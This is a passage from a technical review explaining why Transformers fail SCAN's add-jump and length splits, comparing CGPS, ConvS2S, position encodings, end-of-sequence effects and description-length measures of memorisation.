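In CGPS, each word has a primitive embedding and a function embedding. An LSTM encoder-decoder reads the function embeddings and produces attention weights, which the model uses to average the primitive embeddings and predict an action. Training adds random noise to both kinds of embedding and penalises large values, so the model keeps a difference between two words only if it helps to predict the output. Giving "jump" and "run" different function embeddings doesn't help during training, so those embeddings should end up close together.

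Li and colleagues removed these features in turn:

| Version of CGPS | Add-jump (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 98.8 ± 1.4 |
| One embedding per word instead of two | 63.4 ± 36.3 |
| No noise or penalty on primitive embeddings | 79.8 ± 11.3 |
| No noise or penalty on function embeddings | 29.5 ± 36.3 |
| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1 ± 23.2 |
| Decoder also receives its previous action | 68.8 ± 15.0 |

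Separate embeddings alone are not enough, since the model scores only 14.1% without the noise and penalty. With the noise and penalty but one embedding per word, it averages 63.4%, though some runs succeed and others fail. Limiting how much information the embeddings carry may therefore matter at least as much as separating them. ConvS2S has no such limit apart from ordinary dropout, so CGPS's 98.8% is weak evidence about the effect of eⱼ.

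The four designs compare as follows. All the add-jump scores are means, and the Transformer's score is the higher of the two published for the standard model.

| Model | What sets the attention weights | What the attention returns | Add-jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | encoder outputs | encoder outputs | 3.4% |
| ConvS2S | encoder outputs | encoder outputs plus word embeddings | 69.2% |
| Syntactic Attention | vectors for each word's surroundings | word vectors alone | 78.4% |
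| CGPS | function embeddings, through an LSTM | primitive embeddings alone | 98.8% |

Models score higher when their decoders have more access to plain words, as the inference predicts. But the models also differ in many other ways, including size, training and type of encoder.

### Embeddings as attention values

A cleaner test would change only what the attention returns. Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, came close to this with a recurrent model on a table-lookup task. The model learns eight arbitrary tables, t1 to t8, each mapping every three-bit string to another. For the input "001 t1 t2", it must write 001, then the result of applying t1 to 001, then the result of applying t2 to that.

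They used the input embeddings instead of the encoder states as the attention values, and changed nothing else. Their complete model, seq2attn, has three further changes, including attention that selects a single word at a time.

| Test set | Standard model | Embeddings as values | Full seq2attn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pairs of tables, new input strings | 38% | 83% | 100% |
| New pairs of tables | 43% | 85% | 100% |
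| Pairs with t7 or t8, which training shows only alone | 8% | 31% | 100% |

The embeddings roughly doubled accuracy on the first two tests. On the third test, which most resembles add-jump, accuracy rose by 23 points, but the model was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time. ConvS2S adds the embeddings to the encoder's output instead of replacing it, so the effect there could be smaller. Korrel and colleagues planned to add their module to ConvS2S and a Transformer in later work.

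Transformers also seem to benefit when the decoder can use the outputs of lower encoder layers as well as the top one. In *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) gave each decoder layer its own learned mixture of the outputs of all the encoder's sublayers. They tested it on CoGnition, an English–Chinese translation benchmark with 10,800 test sentences that contain unfamiliar phrases built from familiar words, such as "the waiter he liked". The standard Transformer translated "The waiter he liked picked up his mail" as if the waiter liked to pick up his mail, while the modified model translated it correctly.

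The change cut the share of mistranslated phrases from 28.4% to 20.4%, averaged over six runs. The mixture starts with the first attention sublayer, so it does not include the raw embeddings. Lin and colleagues explain the gain differently, as a better combination of grammatical information from lower layers with meanings from higher ones. Their result is still consistent with the idea that the top encoder layer alone is a poor source for novel compositions.

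### Where separating words from context stops helping

Separating words from context works best when a test swaps one word for another. CGPS does much worse on the maximum compound divergence splits, which recombine the rules. Furrer and colleagues found that it scored 2.0% on the SCAN version, about the same as the standard Transformer and below an LSTM with attention, and 7.1% on the CFQ version, where the Transformer scored 17.8%.

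CFQ does not fit the assumption that each output symbol comes from one input word. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" becomes a query with four clauses, one for each pairing of a director with a film. The query also needs symbols such as SELECT that match no word in the question. Furrer and colleagues had to put extra tokens in front of every question so that CGPS had something to attend to when producing those symbols. They also found that CGPS fell even further behind general-purpose models on splits of moderate difficulty, so its weakness is not limited to the hardest splits.

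Adding information to the decoder seems to carry over better than restricting the information it gets. Lin and colleagues' mixture of layers raised the average score of a model with a pre-trained encoder from 43.4% to 59.4% on the same CFQ splits. ConvS2S also adds the input word embeddings without restricting context, but Furrer and colleagues list no CFQ score for it.

A direct route from word to action may even hurt performance on around-right. Korrel and colleagues tested seq2attn on commands containing "jump around right" after training it without any phrases that combine a verb with "around right". It scored 36%, compared with 0.3% for a standard recurrent model. Most of its errors came from attending to "around" and producing a left turn. In training, "around" appears only with "left", so the word alone reliably predicts LTURN. Syntactic Attention, which uses a similar route, averages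 28.9% on around-right, well below both ConvS2S and the Transformer. CGPS reaches 83.2%, perhaps because its noise and penalties discourage such shortcuts.

The same account fits the synonym test on PCFG SET, where ConvS2S does worse than the Transformer. Direct access to a word's embedding should help most when the word has its own output symbol, as "jump" does. A synonym such as swap_syn has none, so direct access to its embedding gives the decoder no symbol to output.

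*Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) found a similar divide in translation. Its data set tests unfamiliar sentence structures and unfamiliar combinations of known words separately, and translation models did worse on the unfamiliar structures.

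## The case that position encoding is to blame

The Transformer and ConvS2S also represent word order differently. A convolution applies the same weights to a pair of neighbouring words wherever the pair occurs. A Transformer with absolute position encodings might learn what "twice" does at the positions where the word appeared in training, but it needs to learn what "twice" does to the phrase before it.

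### "Twice" in two places

In "run twice", "twice" has index 2 and modifies the word at index 1. In "walk and run twice", it has index 4 and modifies the word at index 3. Suppose a Transformer's training commands contained "twice" only at index 2. An attention head could learn to add 3 to the score between indices 2 and 1, and training would never set the score between indices 4 and 3. With a relative encoding, the head would learn to add 3 for "one place to the left". If all other scores are 0, "twice" gives "run" these weights:

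| Encoding | "run twice" | "walk and run twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Relative | e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95 | e³ / (e³ + 3) = 0.87 |

The absolute head loses the link between the two words when the phrase moves, while the relative head mostly keeps it.

A convolution of width 3 centred on "twice" multiplies the vector for "run" by its left-hand weights W₋₁ and the vector for "twice" by its central weights W₀. If the vectors contain only word embeddings, the result is the same in both commands. But ConvS2S adds an absolute position vector p to each embedding, so moving the phrase two places to the right changes the result by

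W₋₁(p₃ − p₁) + W₀(p₄ − p₂)

ConvS2S can therefore also tie a rule to particular indices, although it depends less on them. When Gehring and colleagues removed all position embeddings from ConvS2S, its English–German translation score fell only from 21.7 to 21.2 BLEU. The lengths of its translations also hardly changed, which they had not expected. They concluded that the convolutions learn relative position within the roughly 25 words they span.

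The example exaggerates the problem for SCAN, because the training commands contain "twice" at every index from 2 to 9. SCAN's gap in position coverage is in the outputs of the length split. The training commands in that split reach the maximum of nine words, but the test outputs take the decoder past step 22, to indices it never used in training.

### The end-of-sequence problem

At each step, a decoder produces either one of the six actions or an end-of-sequence marker, which finishes the output. In the length split's training data, the marker never comes later than the 23rd step. A decoder can fit these data by learning to stop when it has carried out the whole command, or by learning to stop around step 23 regardless of how much of the command remains.

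In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether models produce the right actions separately from whether they stop at the right point. They trained some models normally and others on outputs without the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker. In the "length oracle" test, they prevented models from producing the marker and ended each output at the correct length. They also raised the maximum output length in training from 22 actions to as many as 40. The scores are medians of five runs.

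| Model | Trained with marker? | Length oracle? | Cutoff 22 | Cutoff 26 | Cutoff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | no | 16% | 61% | 85% |
| LSTM | yes | yes | 18% | 71% | 95% |
| LSTM | no | yes | 61% | 83% | 100% |
| Transformer | yes | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | yes | yes | 53% | 76% | 97% |
| Transformer | no | yes | 58% | 82% | 100% |

The Transformer fails mostly because it ends its output in the wrong place, even when it can produce the correct actions. At cutoff 40, the test set contains only commands that join two 24-action phrases, such as "walk around left thrice and run around right thrice", so every correct output has 48 actions. The Transformer gets none of these commands right on its own, but it gets almost all of them right when it is given the output length.

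The LSTM fails differently. At cutoff 22, supplying the length adds only two points, but also leaving the marker out of training adds another 43. Learning to predict the marker therefore seems to make the LSTM worse at continuing. Newman and colleagues plotted the decoder's internal vectors and found that the vectors stop changing once the marker becomes the most likely prediction, a state the researchers call a length attractor. The network then tends to repeat its last action or produce irrelevant ones.

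An LSTM has no position encoding, so position encoding can't be the only source of the end-of-sequence problem. Newman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LSTMs can count steps in their memory, so they can learn that way when outputs usually end. The problem also matters less outside synthetic tasks. On German–English translation, removing the end-of-sequence marker from training didn't consistently improve results on long sentences, perhaps because real sentences contain other clues to their length.

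### Relative encodings and longer outputs

If absolute positions cause the Transformer to stop too early, relative positions should help. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, tested this on the same SCAN cutoffs. They trained their models with the marker and gave them no help with length. They used relative encodings inside the encoder and inside the decoder, and no position signal in the attention between them. They also tried a Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer, so that an operation it learns in one layer is available in all the others. These are again medians of five runs:

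| Model | Cutoff 22 | Cutoff 24 | Cutoff 25 | Cutoff 26 | Cutoff 27 | Cutoff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 0% | 4% | 19% | 29% | 30% | 0% |
| Transformer, relative | 20% | 12% | 31% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared layers, absolute | 2% | 5% | 14% | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Shared layers, relative | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At cutoff 26, relative encoding raises the accuracy of the model with shared layers from 21% to 100%. With absolute encoding, that model scores slightly below the standard one, so sharing layers doesn't help on its own. Csordás and colleagues also made their models deeper than earlier ones, but the models with absolute encoding were deeper too and still failed.

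SCAN's grammar may explain why accuracy rises only from 0% to 20% at the standard cutoff of 22 actions. Newman and colleagues note that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice", which requires 24 actions and is therefore missing from the training set. The exact count is 3,144 of 3,920, so a model that handled length perfectly but never produced the action sequences for these phrases would score 19.8%.

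The same calculation works at cutoff 24, where the training set includes the eight previously missing phrases, but only as complete commands. Of the test commands, 12.5% contain none of these phrases, and the models with relative encoding score 12%. At cutoff 25, training includes 192 commands that join one of these phrases to a single action, as in "run and walk around left thrice", and scores begin to rise sharply.

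These matches suggest that relative encoding solves the length problem almost completely and leaves a problem much like add-jump, in which the model handles a phrase on its own but not in combination. Csordás and colleagues also conclude that the remaining difficulty is new compositions. The 19.8% ceiling may explain two results on the length split that Furrer and colleagues left unexplained, the Evolved Transformer's 19.8% and T5-small's 19.4%, since T5 uses a relative bias and the Evolved Transformer has convolutions, which encode relative order.

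Other work supports the idea that unfamiliar indices cause trouble. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) argues that ordinary encodings give longer sequences position signals unlike those in training. Its remedy is to label short training sequences with random indices from a much longer range. On one synthetic task, a model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens did well on lengths from 41 to 500. It also reached high accuracy much sooner than a model with ordinary relative encodings trained on sequences of up to 500 tokens.

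Position also matters on PCFG SET, and there the benefit goes beyond length. Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón (2021), in *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, compared a standard Transformer with one that used relative encodings:

| PCFG SET test | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Productivity (more functions) | 34.2% | 65.1% |
| Systematicity (unseen pairs of functions) | 64.8% | 85.7% |

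Some of the gain on unseen pairs comes from learning the task better overall, since accuracy on the random split also rose by 11.5 points. The size of the gain also depends on the rest of the set-up. Csordás and colleagues trained a standard Transformer for longer than earlier models, and it reached 87% on systematicity with absolute encoding and 89% with relative encoding.

The benefit does not extend to every compositional test. On CFQ's maximum compound divergence splits, all four of Csordás and colleagues' models averaged 20%. On COGS, which requires translating English sentences with words in new grammatical roles into logical formulas, the standard Transformer scored 80% with absolute encoding and 81% with relative encoding. Csordás and colleagues did not test add-jump.

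### Seven encodings and no gain on add-jump

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* by comparing seven position encodings on twelve tasks. They used two-layer Transformers and averaged results over at least three runs. One encoding was the original absolute one, and the other six were relative. The relative encodings give each distance a learned vector, a learned bias on the attention score, or both. Each of these three types comes in two versions. One uses distances only within the encoder and within the decoder, and the other also uses distances between output and input positions.

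| Encoding | Addition | Reversing a list | Duplicating a list | SCAN length | Add-jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Relative: vector | 0.4% | 42.2% | 48.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Relative: bias | 0.2% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Relative: both | 0.3% | 48.6% | 44.4% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| Vector, also output to input | 98.8% | 78.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
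| Bias, also output to input | 14.0% | 5.6% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Both, also output to input | 97.8% | 73.7% | 1.7% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Position encoding greatly affects performance on addition. The training sums have at most eight digits and the test sums have nine or ten, but all numbers are padded to the same length, so each output digit is always the same distance from the two input digits above it. An encoding that represents this distance lets the model find them. In duplication, the distance between an output digit and its source changes with the length of the list, which may be why two of the same encodings fail there.

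None of this carries over to add-jump, where all seven encodings score between 0.2% and 1.1%. Larger models don't help either. Ontañón and colleagues tried models with up to six layers, one of the relative encodings and a mechanism for copying input words, and none scored above 1.0%.

The table also gives a score for a learned distance bias without a gate, which Chaabouni and colleagues did not report. The score, 0.7%, fits their remark that such changes didn't help on their own, although the two groups used different model sizes and training settings.

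The add-jump commands show that position can't be the main obstacle. "Jump twice" has exactly the same position signals as "run twice", whether the encoding is absolute or relative, and only the word is unfamiliar. "Jump" has an unfamiliar index only when it comes later in a command, as in "walk and jump". In 3,422 of the 7,706 test commands, "jump" appears only as the first word, as it does in training. A Transformer that failed only when "jump" had a new index would get all of these right and score at least 44%, but the two published scores for standard Transformers are 1.0% and 3.4%.

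Position encoding is a slightly more plausible cause on the output side. In training, JUMP appears only as the first action, so a decoder with absolute positions might learn to produce it only at step 1. But relative encodings remove absolute positions from the decoder too, and the score stays near zero.

ConvS2S's results also count against blaming position encoding. It has absolute position embeddings and still scores 69.2% on add-jump, so absolute positions don't prevent a model from using a new verb. On the length split, where position does matter, Dessì and Baroni found that ConvS2S fails about as badly as the standard Transformer. The relative order that its convolutions also supply doesn't seem to explain its success on add-jump, since the Transformers of Ontañón and colleagues had relative order too and failed.

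Position encoding doesn't explain the around-right results either, because "around left" occupies the same positions in training as "around right" does in the test. Position encoding therefore explains most of the Transformer's trouble with longer outputs and part of its trouble with PCFG SET, but almost none of its gap to ConvS2S on add-jump.

### Models with no position encoding

The models in these comparisons have an encoder, which needs a position signal. Most current language models have only a decoder, whose causal mask lets them recover position without one. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved this with a simple construction. Suppose all the keys in the first layer are equal, so the token at position t gives a weight of 1/t to each of the t tokens it can see. If the first token has a value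 of 1 and all others have 0, the weighted average is

(1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … = 1/t

The feed-forward sublayer can turn 1/t into t, the absolute position. A later layer can then compute relative distance, because if the query at position t contains the pair (1, −t) and the key at position i contains the pair (i, 1), their dot product is i − t.

A model that can represent position in this way won't necessarily learn to do so. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore trained decoder-only Transformers of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including the length splits of SCAN and PCFG SET, with three seeds for each. They compared no encoding with four explicit ones:

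- the original sine and cosine waves
- T5's learned bias for each distance
- ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with distance
- rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its index

Rotary encoding is now the usual choice in large language models. Although it starts from absolute indices, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. If R(iθ) is a rotation by i times the angle θ, then

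(R(iθ) q) · (R(jθ) u) = q · R((j − i)θ) u

All the models learned the training lengths almost perfectly. On longer inputs, T5's bias usually did best among the explicit encodings, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary and absolute encodings did poorly. Models with no encoding matched or beat those with T5's bias. On SCAN inputs, the attention patterns of the models with no encoding most closely resembled those of models with T5's bias, which suggests they had learned to track relative distance.

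Kazemnejad and colleagues summarise their comparison by ranking the position encodings across tasks, which shows their order more clearly than the size of the differences between them. Their SCAN test used the length split, so the result does not apply to the add-jump split.

### Rotary encoding and unfamiliar distances

Later work has also found that rotary encoding often extends badly to longer inputs. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), it performed near the lower bound on several algorithmic tasks when inputs were longer than those in training, while ALiBi was the most robust. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025), both rotary and absolute encodings reached only about 56% on a task that requires finding a pattern that is always at the right-hand end of the input, so distances between tokens are of limited use.

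Rotary encoding does better when the task depends on a distance the model has already learned. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested models on attending to a token a fixed number of places back. As the sequences grew from 12 tokens to 48, accuracy with rotary encoding fell only from 100% to 83%, while accuracy with absolute encoding fell to about 7%, near the 5% chance level. The rotary model selected the correct distance at every length, but its attention to that distance weakened as the sequences grew, as in the "twice" example, where more words compete for the same total weight.

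A relative encoding can remove a model's need to have seen a particular position in training, but the model may still need to have seen a particular distance. To separate the two, Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, fixed the input length at 256 tokens and changed only the distances within it. Their models learned to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 places, and were then tested on shorter and longer delays.

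All the models did well on the delays they had trained on. On new delays, models with no position encoding did best and those with rotary encoding did worst, with ALiBi in between. All the indices had appeared in the rotary models' training, so unfamiliar indices can't explain their failure. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the range of new delays that a model could handle grew more slowly than the training range.

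These results have two caveats. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, although they say the runs differed little. Models with no encoding do well only when large enough. Small ones struggled to learn the copying task even at the delays used in training, where explicit encodings were much more reliable.

SCAN's commands would hardly expose this weakness, because a modifier is at most three places from its verb and training covers all those distances. A decoder that has to keep count through an output of 48 actions is more likely to have to handle distances that did not occur in training.

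Researchers also disagree about whether rotary encoding helps a model carry a skill from one task to another. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one. Models with rotary encoding were consistently better than models with no position encoding at extending the first task to longer inputs. When Nevermann and Gros combined two copying tasks with different delays, adding the second task mostly made rotary models worse at new delays, but it often helped models with ALiBi or no position encoding at moderately longer delays.

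Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that explicit position encodings help a language model learn quickly but stop it from handling longer inputs later. They therefore train with the encodings, remove them, and briefly retrain the model without them. The resulting models handle longer inputs without any training on them and perform as well as before at the original lengths.

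## The case that Transformers prefer to memorise

Attention span, gates and position encoding all affect how a model processes a command. The Transformer might also fail add-jump because it learns that any command containing "jump" gives a single JUMP. A learner that tends to memorise examples instead of extracting patterns might do this. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested for this tendency by training models on data that two rules fit equally well and checking which rule each model followed on new inputs.

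The researchers' simplest score is the share of training runs that follow a given rule on every held-out input. Many runs follow neither rule perfectly and so count towards neither rule's score. The researchers therefore also used description length, which can detect weaker preferences.

### Description length as a measure of bias

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a set of outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs, and both hold identical copies of an untrained model. The sender transmits the training outputs first, and both copies train on them. For each held-out input, the model then gives some probability p to the output that the rule under test requires. A standard result in coding theory lets the sender transmit that output in −ln p nats. Both copies then retrain from scratch with the new example included, and the sender moves on to the next output. The total is

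L = −Σₜ ln pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ)

where yₜ is the t-th held-out output and pₜ₋₁ is the probability from a model trained on everything sent before it. The procedure runs once for each rule. The training outputs cost the same both times, so they drop out of the comparison.

Here is an invented case with three held-out commands:

| Command | Probability of the compositional output | Cost in nats | Probability of the memorised output | Cost in nats |
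|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 1.02 | | 3.58 |

The model is biased towards composition because the compositional continuation has the shorter code. The gap of 2.56 nats means the model gives this continuation about 13 times the probability of the memorised one. Each continuation's code length depends on the model's first prediction and how fast it learns. If the model had kept assigning a probability of 0.1 to each of the memorised continuation's three outputs, the code for that continuation would have been 6.91 nats long.

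The measure does not count the size of the model separately, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that this is reasonable because the receiver can rebuild the trained model by repeating the training, so the bits that encode the outputs must already describe the model.

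### Forty symbols and one modifier

The main task is a simplified version of SCAN. It has 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol, and one modifier, "thrice", which goes before a symbol and triples its output. Training contains all 40 symbols on their own, but only 6, 24 or 36 of them with "thrice". For a held-out symbol a with output b, the compositional rule turns "thrice a" into b b b. The memorising rule gives b, the output the model learned for a alone.

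Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained 100 copies of each model, with one encoder layer and one decoder layer. The table gives total description lengths in nats, with the cost per held-out command in parentheses:

| Symbols seen with "thrice" | Held-out commands | ConvS2S, composing | ConvS2S, memorising | Transformer, composing | Transformer, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 131.6 (3.9) | 29.7 (0.9) | 1,235.0 (36.3) | 53.9 (1.6) |
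| 24 | 16 | 13.8 (0.9) | 84.6 (5.3) | 586.2 (36.6) | 26.5 (1.7) |
| 36 | 4 | 1.4 (0.4) | 49.9 (12.5) | 147.8 (37.0) | 6.4 (1.6) |

With 36 examples of "thrice", the Transformer strongly prefers to memorise, while ConvS2S strongly prefers to compose. But ConvS2S also prefers to memorise when it has seen only six examples, so its bias towards composition depends on the number of examples.

The Transformer's totals fall from row to row only because fewer commands remain to encode. The number of nats it needs per command hardly changes, so it learned almost nothing about the other commands from 30 more examples of "thrice". It also does worse than chance on the compositional rule. A model that guessed uniformly among the 40 output symbols and the end-of-sequence marker would need about 15 nats for each tripled output, whereas the Transformer needs about 37 because it is confident in a different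 answer.

The shares of perfect runs also support this, though less reliably. With 36 examples, 75% of ConvS2S runs composed perfectly, and 82% of Transformer runs memorised perfectly. An appendix to the same paper lists 0% for a Transformer with the same settings and description lengths, so the 82% figure warrants some caution.

In a larger version with 1,000 symbols, Kharitonov and Chaabouni started with ten examples of "thrice" and added ten at a time. The description length of the compositional rule fell almost to zero after about 20 examples for ConvS2S and more than 600 for an LSTM without attention. The Transformer improved only slightly, and its results varied widely between runs, even though it had two layers in this experiment.

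### A wider Transformer changes sides

The Transformer's preference in the 40-symbol task depends on the size of its embeddings. The main experiment used vectors of only 16 numbers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni repeated it with larger ones, using 20 runs for each size and 36 examples of "thrice":

| Embedding size | Transformer, composing | Transformer, memorising | ConvS2S, composing | ConvS2S, memorising |
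|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 147.8 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 49.9 |
| 64 | 103.3 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 112.1 |
| 256 | 70.8 | 107.5 | 0.2 | 139.5 |

At size 256, the Transformer needs a shorter code for the compositional rule. The LSTM also benefits, with the share of perfectly compositional runs rising from zero at size 16 to at least 85% at size 256.

The original comparison may have put the Transformer at a disadvantage. In its standard design, the embedding size is also the size of the vectors in every layer, and these vectors are divided among the attention heads. With 16 numbers and eight heads, each head gets only two. ConvS2S had the same small embeddings but 512 units in its convolutions. Changing the width of the Transformer's feed-forward layers or its dropout rate did not change its preference for memorising.

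Even with the reversal, the Transformer does poorly at the task. Encoding the compositional answers to four commands still takes 70.8 nats, almost 18 per command, which is worse than uniform guessing. Only 10% of the wide Transformers composed perfectly, compared with 95% of ConvS2S runs at the same size. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that Transformers inherently prefer this kind of memorising, but ConvS2S keeps a large advantage.

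### No preference for memorising on SCAN

On SCAN's add-jump split, ConvS2S needed fewer nats to encode the real grammar than the single-JUMP rule at every kernel width. The same was true of every other model that Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained, including those that scored almost zero on the test. The Transformer needed 7,300 nats for the real grammar and 23,700 for the single-JUMP rule, and the LSTM with attention needed 9,100 and 34,800. Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a preference for memorising does not cause the failure on SCAN.

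The Transformer's outputs are the strongest support for this conclusion. A model that had learned the single-JUMP rule would answer JUMP to nearly every test command, but the Transformer gave that answer less than 1% of the time and followed neither rule.

The description lengths are harder to interpret. To save computation, Kharitonov and Chaabouni sent the 7,706 test outputs in blocks of 1,024 and retrained the model only between blocks. For the last 87% of the test, the model had therefore already trained on at least 1,024 commands that combine "jump" with other words. The recurrent network of Bastings and colleagues needed only 32 such commands to pass the split. The lengths mostly show that SCAN's rules are easier to learn than the single-JUMP rule once examples are available, and are weaker evidence of what a model does before it has seen any.

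The results on the two tasks are still compatible. The 40-symbol task has one modifier, while SCAN shows many modifiers applied to several verbs besides "jump". Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that this training may carry over to "jump" and make the compositional rule the simplest one available. Their SCAN Transformer also had four layers and an embedding size of 64.

### Where ConvS2S memorises more

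A counting experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggests that Transformers are not generally more inclined to memorise than ConvS2S. Models were trained on a single example, such as 40 a's as input and 40 b's as output, then tested on inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer. They could either count the a's or always write 40 b's. The Transformer and ConvS2S both almost always wrote the same number of b's whatever the input. The description length of the counting rule was 661 nats for ConvS2S and 116 for the Transformer, so ConvS2S was much further from learning to count. An LSTM without attention counted correctly in all 100 runs.

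Hupkes and colleagues tested for memorisation by adding exceptions to PCFG SET. They gave four pairs of functions a false meaning whenever both functions in a pair appeared together. For example, "echo remove_first A , B C" should give B C C, but the training data gave A B C. A model can get these examples right only by memorising them, so wrong answers that follow the normal rule suggest that it has learned the rule.

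The exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the less common function in each pair. At the peak during training, the Transformer applied the normal rule to 88% of them and ConvS2S to 79%. The standard deviations are 7 and 6 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The contrast was clearer when the exceptions were ten times rarer. The Transformer then kept following the rule until the end of training, and only ConvS2S memorised some of the exceptions. Hupkes and colleagues don't treat this as a weakness of ConvS2S, because a good learner should handle both rules and exceptions.

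### Starting weights can decide between the two

The same Transformer design can also either compose or memorise, depending on how large its random starting weights are. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which a number x is followed by two operation tokens. Each token stands for one of four operations (add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8), so there are 16 ordered pairs.

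In training, fourteen pairs had correct answers, but "subtract 2, subtract 8" had the answer x − 6 instead of x − 10. The reverse order, "subtract 8, subtract 2", never appeared. A model that has learned the separate operations should answer x − 10 for the missing pair, while one that has memorised whole pairs and ignores their order should answer x − 6.

Transformers with small starting weights answered x − 10, and those with larger ones answered x − 6. With very large starting weights, deeper models also did badly on pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues drew the starting weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ). For d = 400, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.008 at γ = 0.8. The researchers suggest that a network with small starting weights begins simple and becomes only as complex as the data require, and that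 four separate operations are simpler than a list of pairs.

Their follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found the same transition in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained on a version without the false answer. A stronger penalty on large weights also helped. Combining small starting weights with a strong penalty improved results on SCAN's "turn left" split, which a standard Transformer can already pass, but not on add-jump.

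### Which model is "more compositional"?

The ranking of the two architectures reverses on nested inputs. On Kharitonov and Chaabouni's strings such as aaaabaaaa, ConvS2S followed the fifth-symbol rule, while most Transformers followed the middle-symbol rule, which respects the nesting. Shorter description lengths indicate stronger preferences. For ConvS2S, the description length was almost zero for the fifth-symbol rule and 202.6 nats for the middle-symbol rule. For the Transformer, it was 35.0 nats for the fifth-symbol rule and 4.8 for the middle-symbol rule. Every Transformer run with embeddings of size 64 or more followed the middle-symbol rule.

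"Compositional" can reasonably mean either applying a modifier to a new word or respecting nested structure. ConvS2S has the more useful bias for the first and the Transformer for the second, so calling either model compositional makes sense only if the task is specified. To apply a modifier to "jump" as it does to "run", a model must represent the two words as interchangeable, which doesn't help it find the middle of a string.

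Newer architectures show a similar split. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several non-convolutional models on artificial languages that obey two rules. They then gave the models prompts that broke one rule and checked whether the models still followed the other. Transformers did best on languages with nesting or several matched counts, but LSTMs beat them on simpler languages that depend on whether a count is even.

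Transformers do not always prefer nested structure either. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained models to turn statements into questions. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", an example from later work, the correct question begins with "Does", the main verb's auxiliary, but a rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't". The training examples fitted both rules. On new sentences where the rules give different answers, the median Transformer chose the correct first word 0.03% of the time, less often than any of the recurrent networks.

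The training objective explains only part of this. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that Transformers usually failed on the same task when trained only to produce the question, but averaged about 75% when trained to predict every word of the statement and the question. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the nested rule becomes the simpler explanation when a model has to account for whole sentences. But Kharitonov and Chaabouni's Transformers preferred the nested rule even though they were trained only on outputs.

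A model can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained Transformer that got 30% of the new questions right and searched for subsets of its attention heads that could work on their own. One subset scored 100% on the new questions, while another followed the first-auxiliary rule and scored 0%. An overall score therefore shows which rule currently dominates, but the other may still be present.

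Transformers that learn the same data perfectly can still learn different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones. Penalising large weights pushed two-layer models towards the nesting rule but one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule. Among the deeper models, the random seed also influenced which rule a model learned.

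## The case that data and training recipe explain the gap

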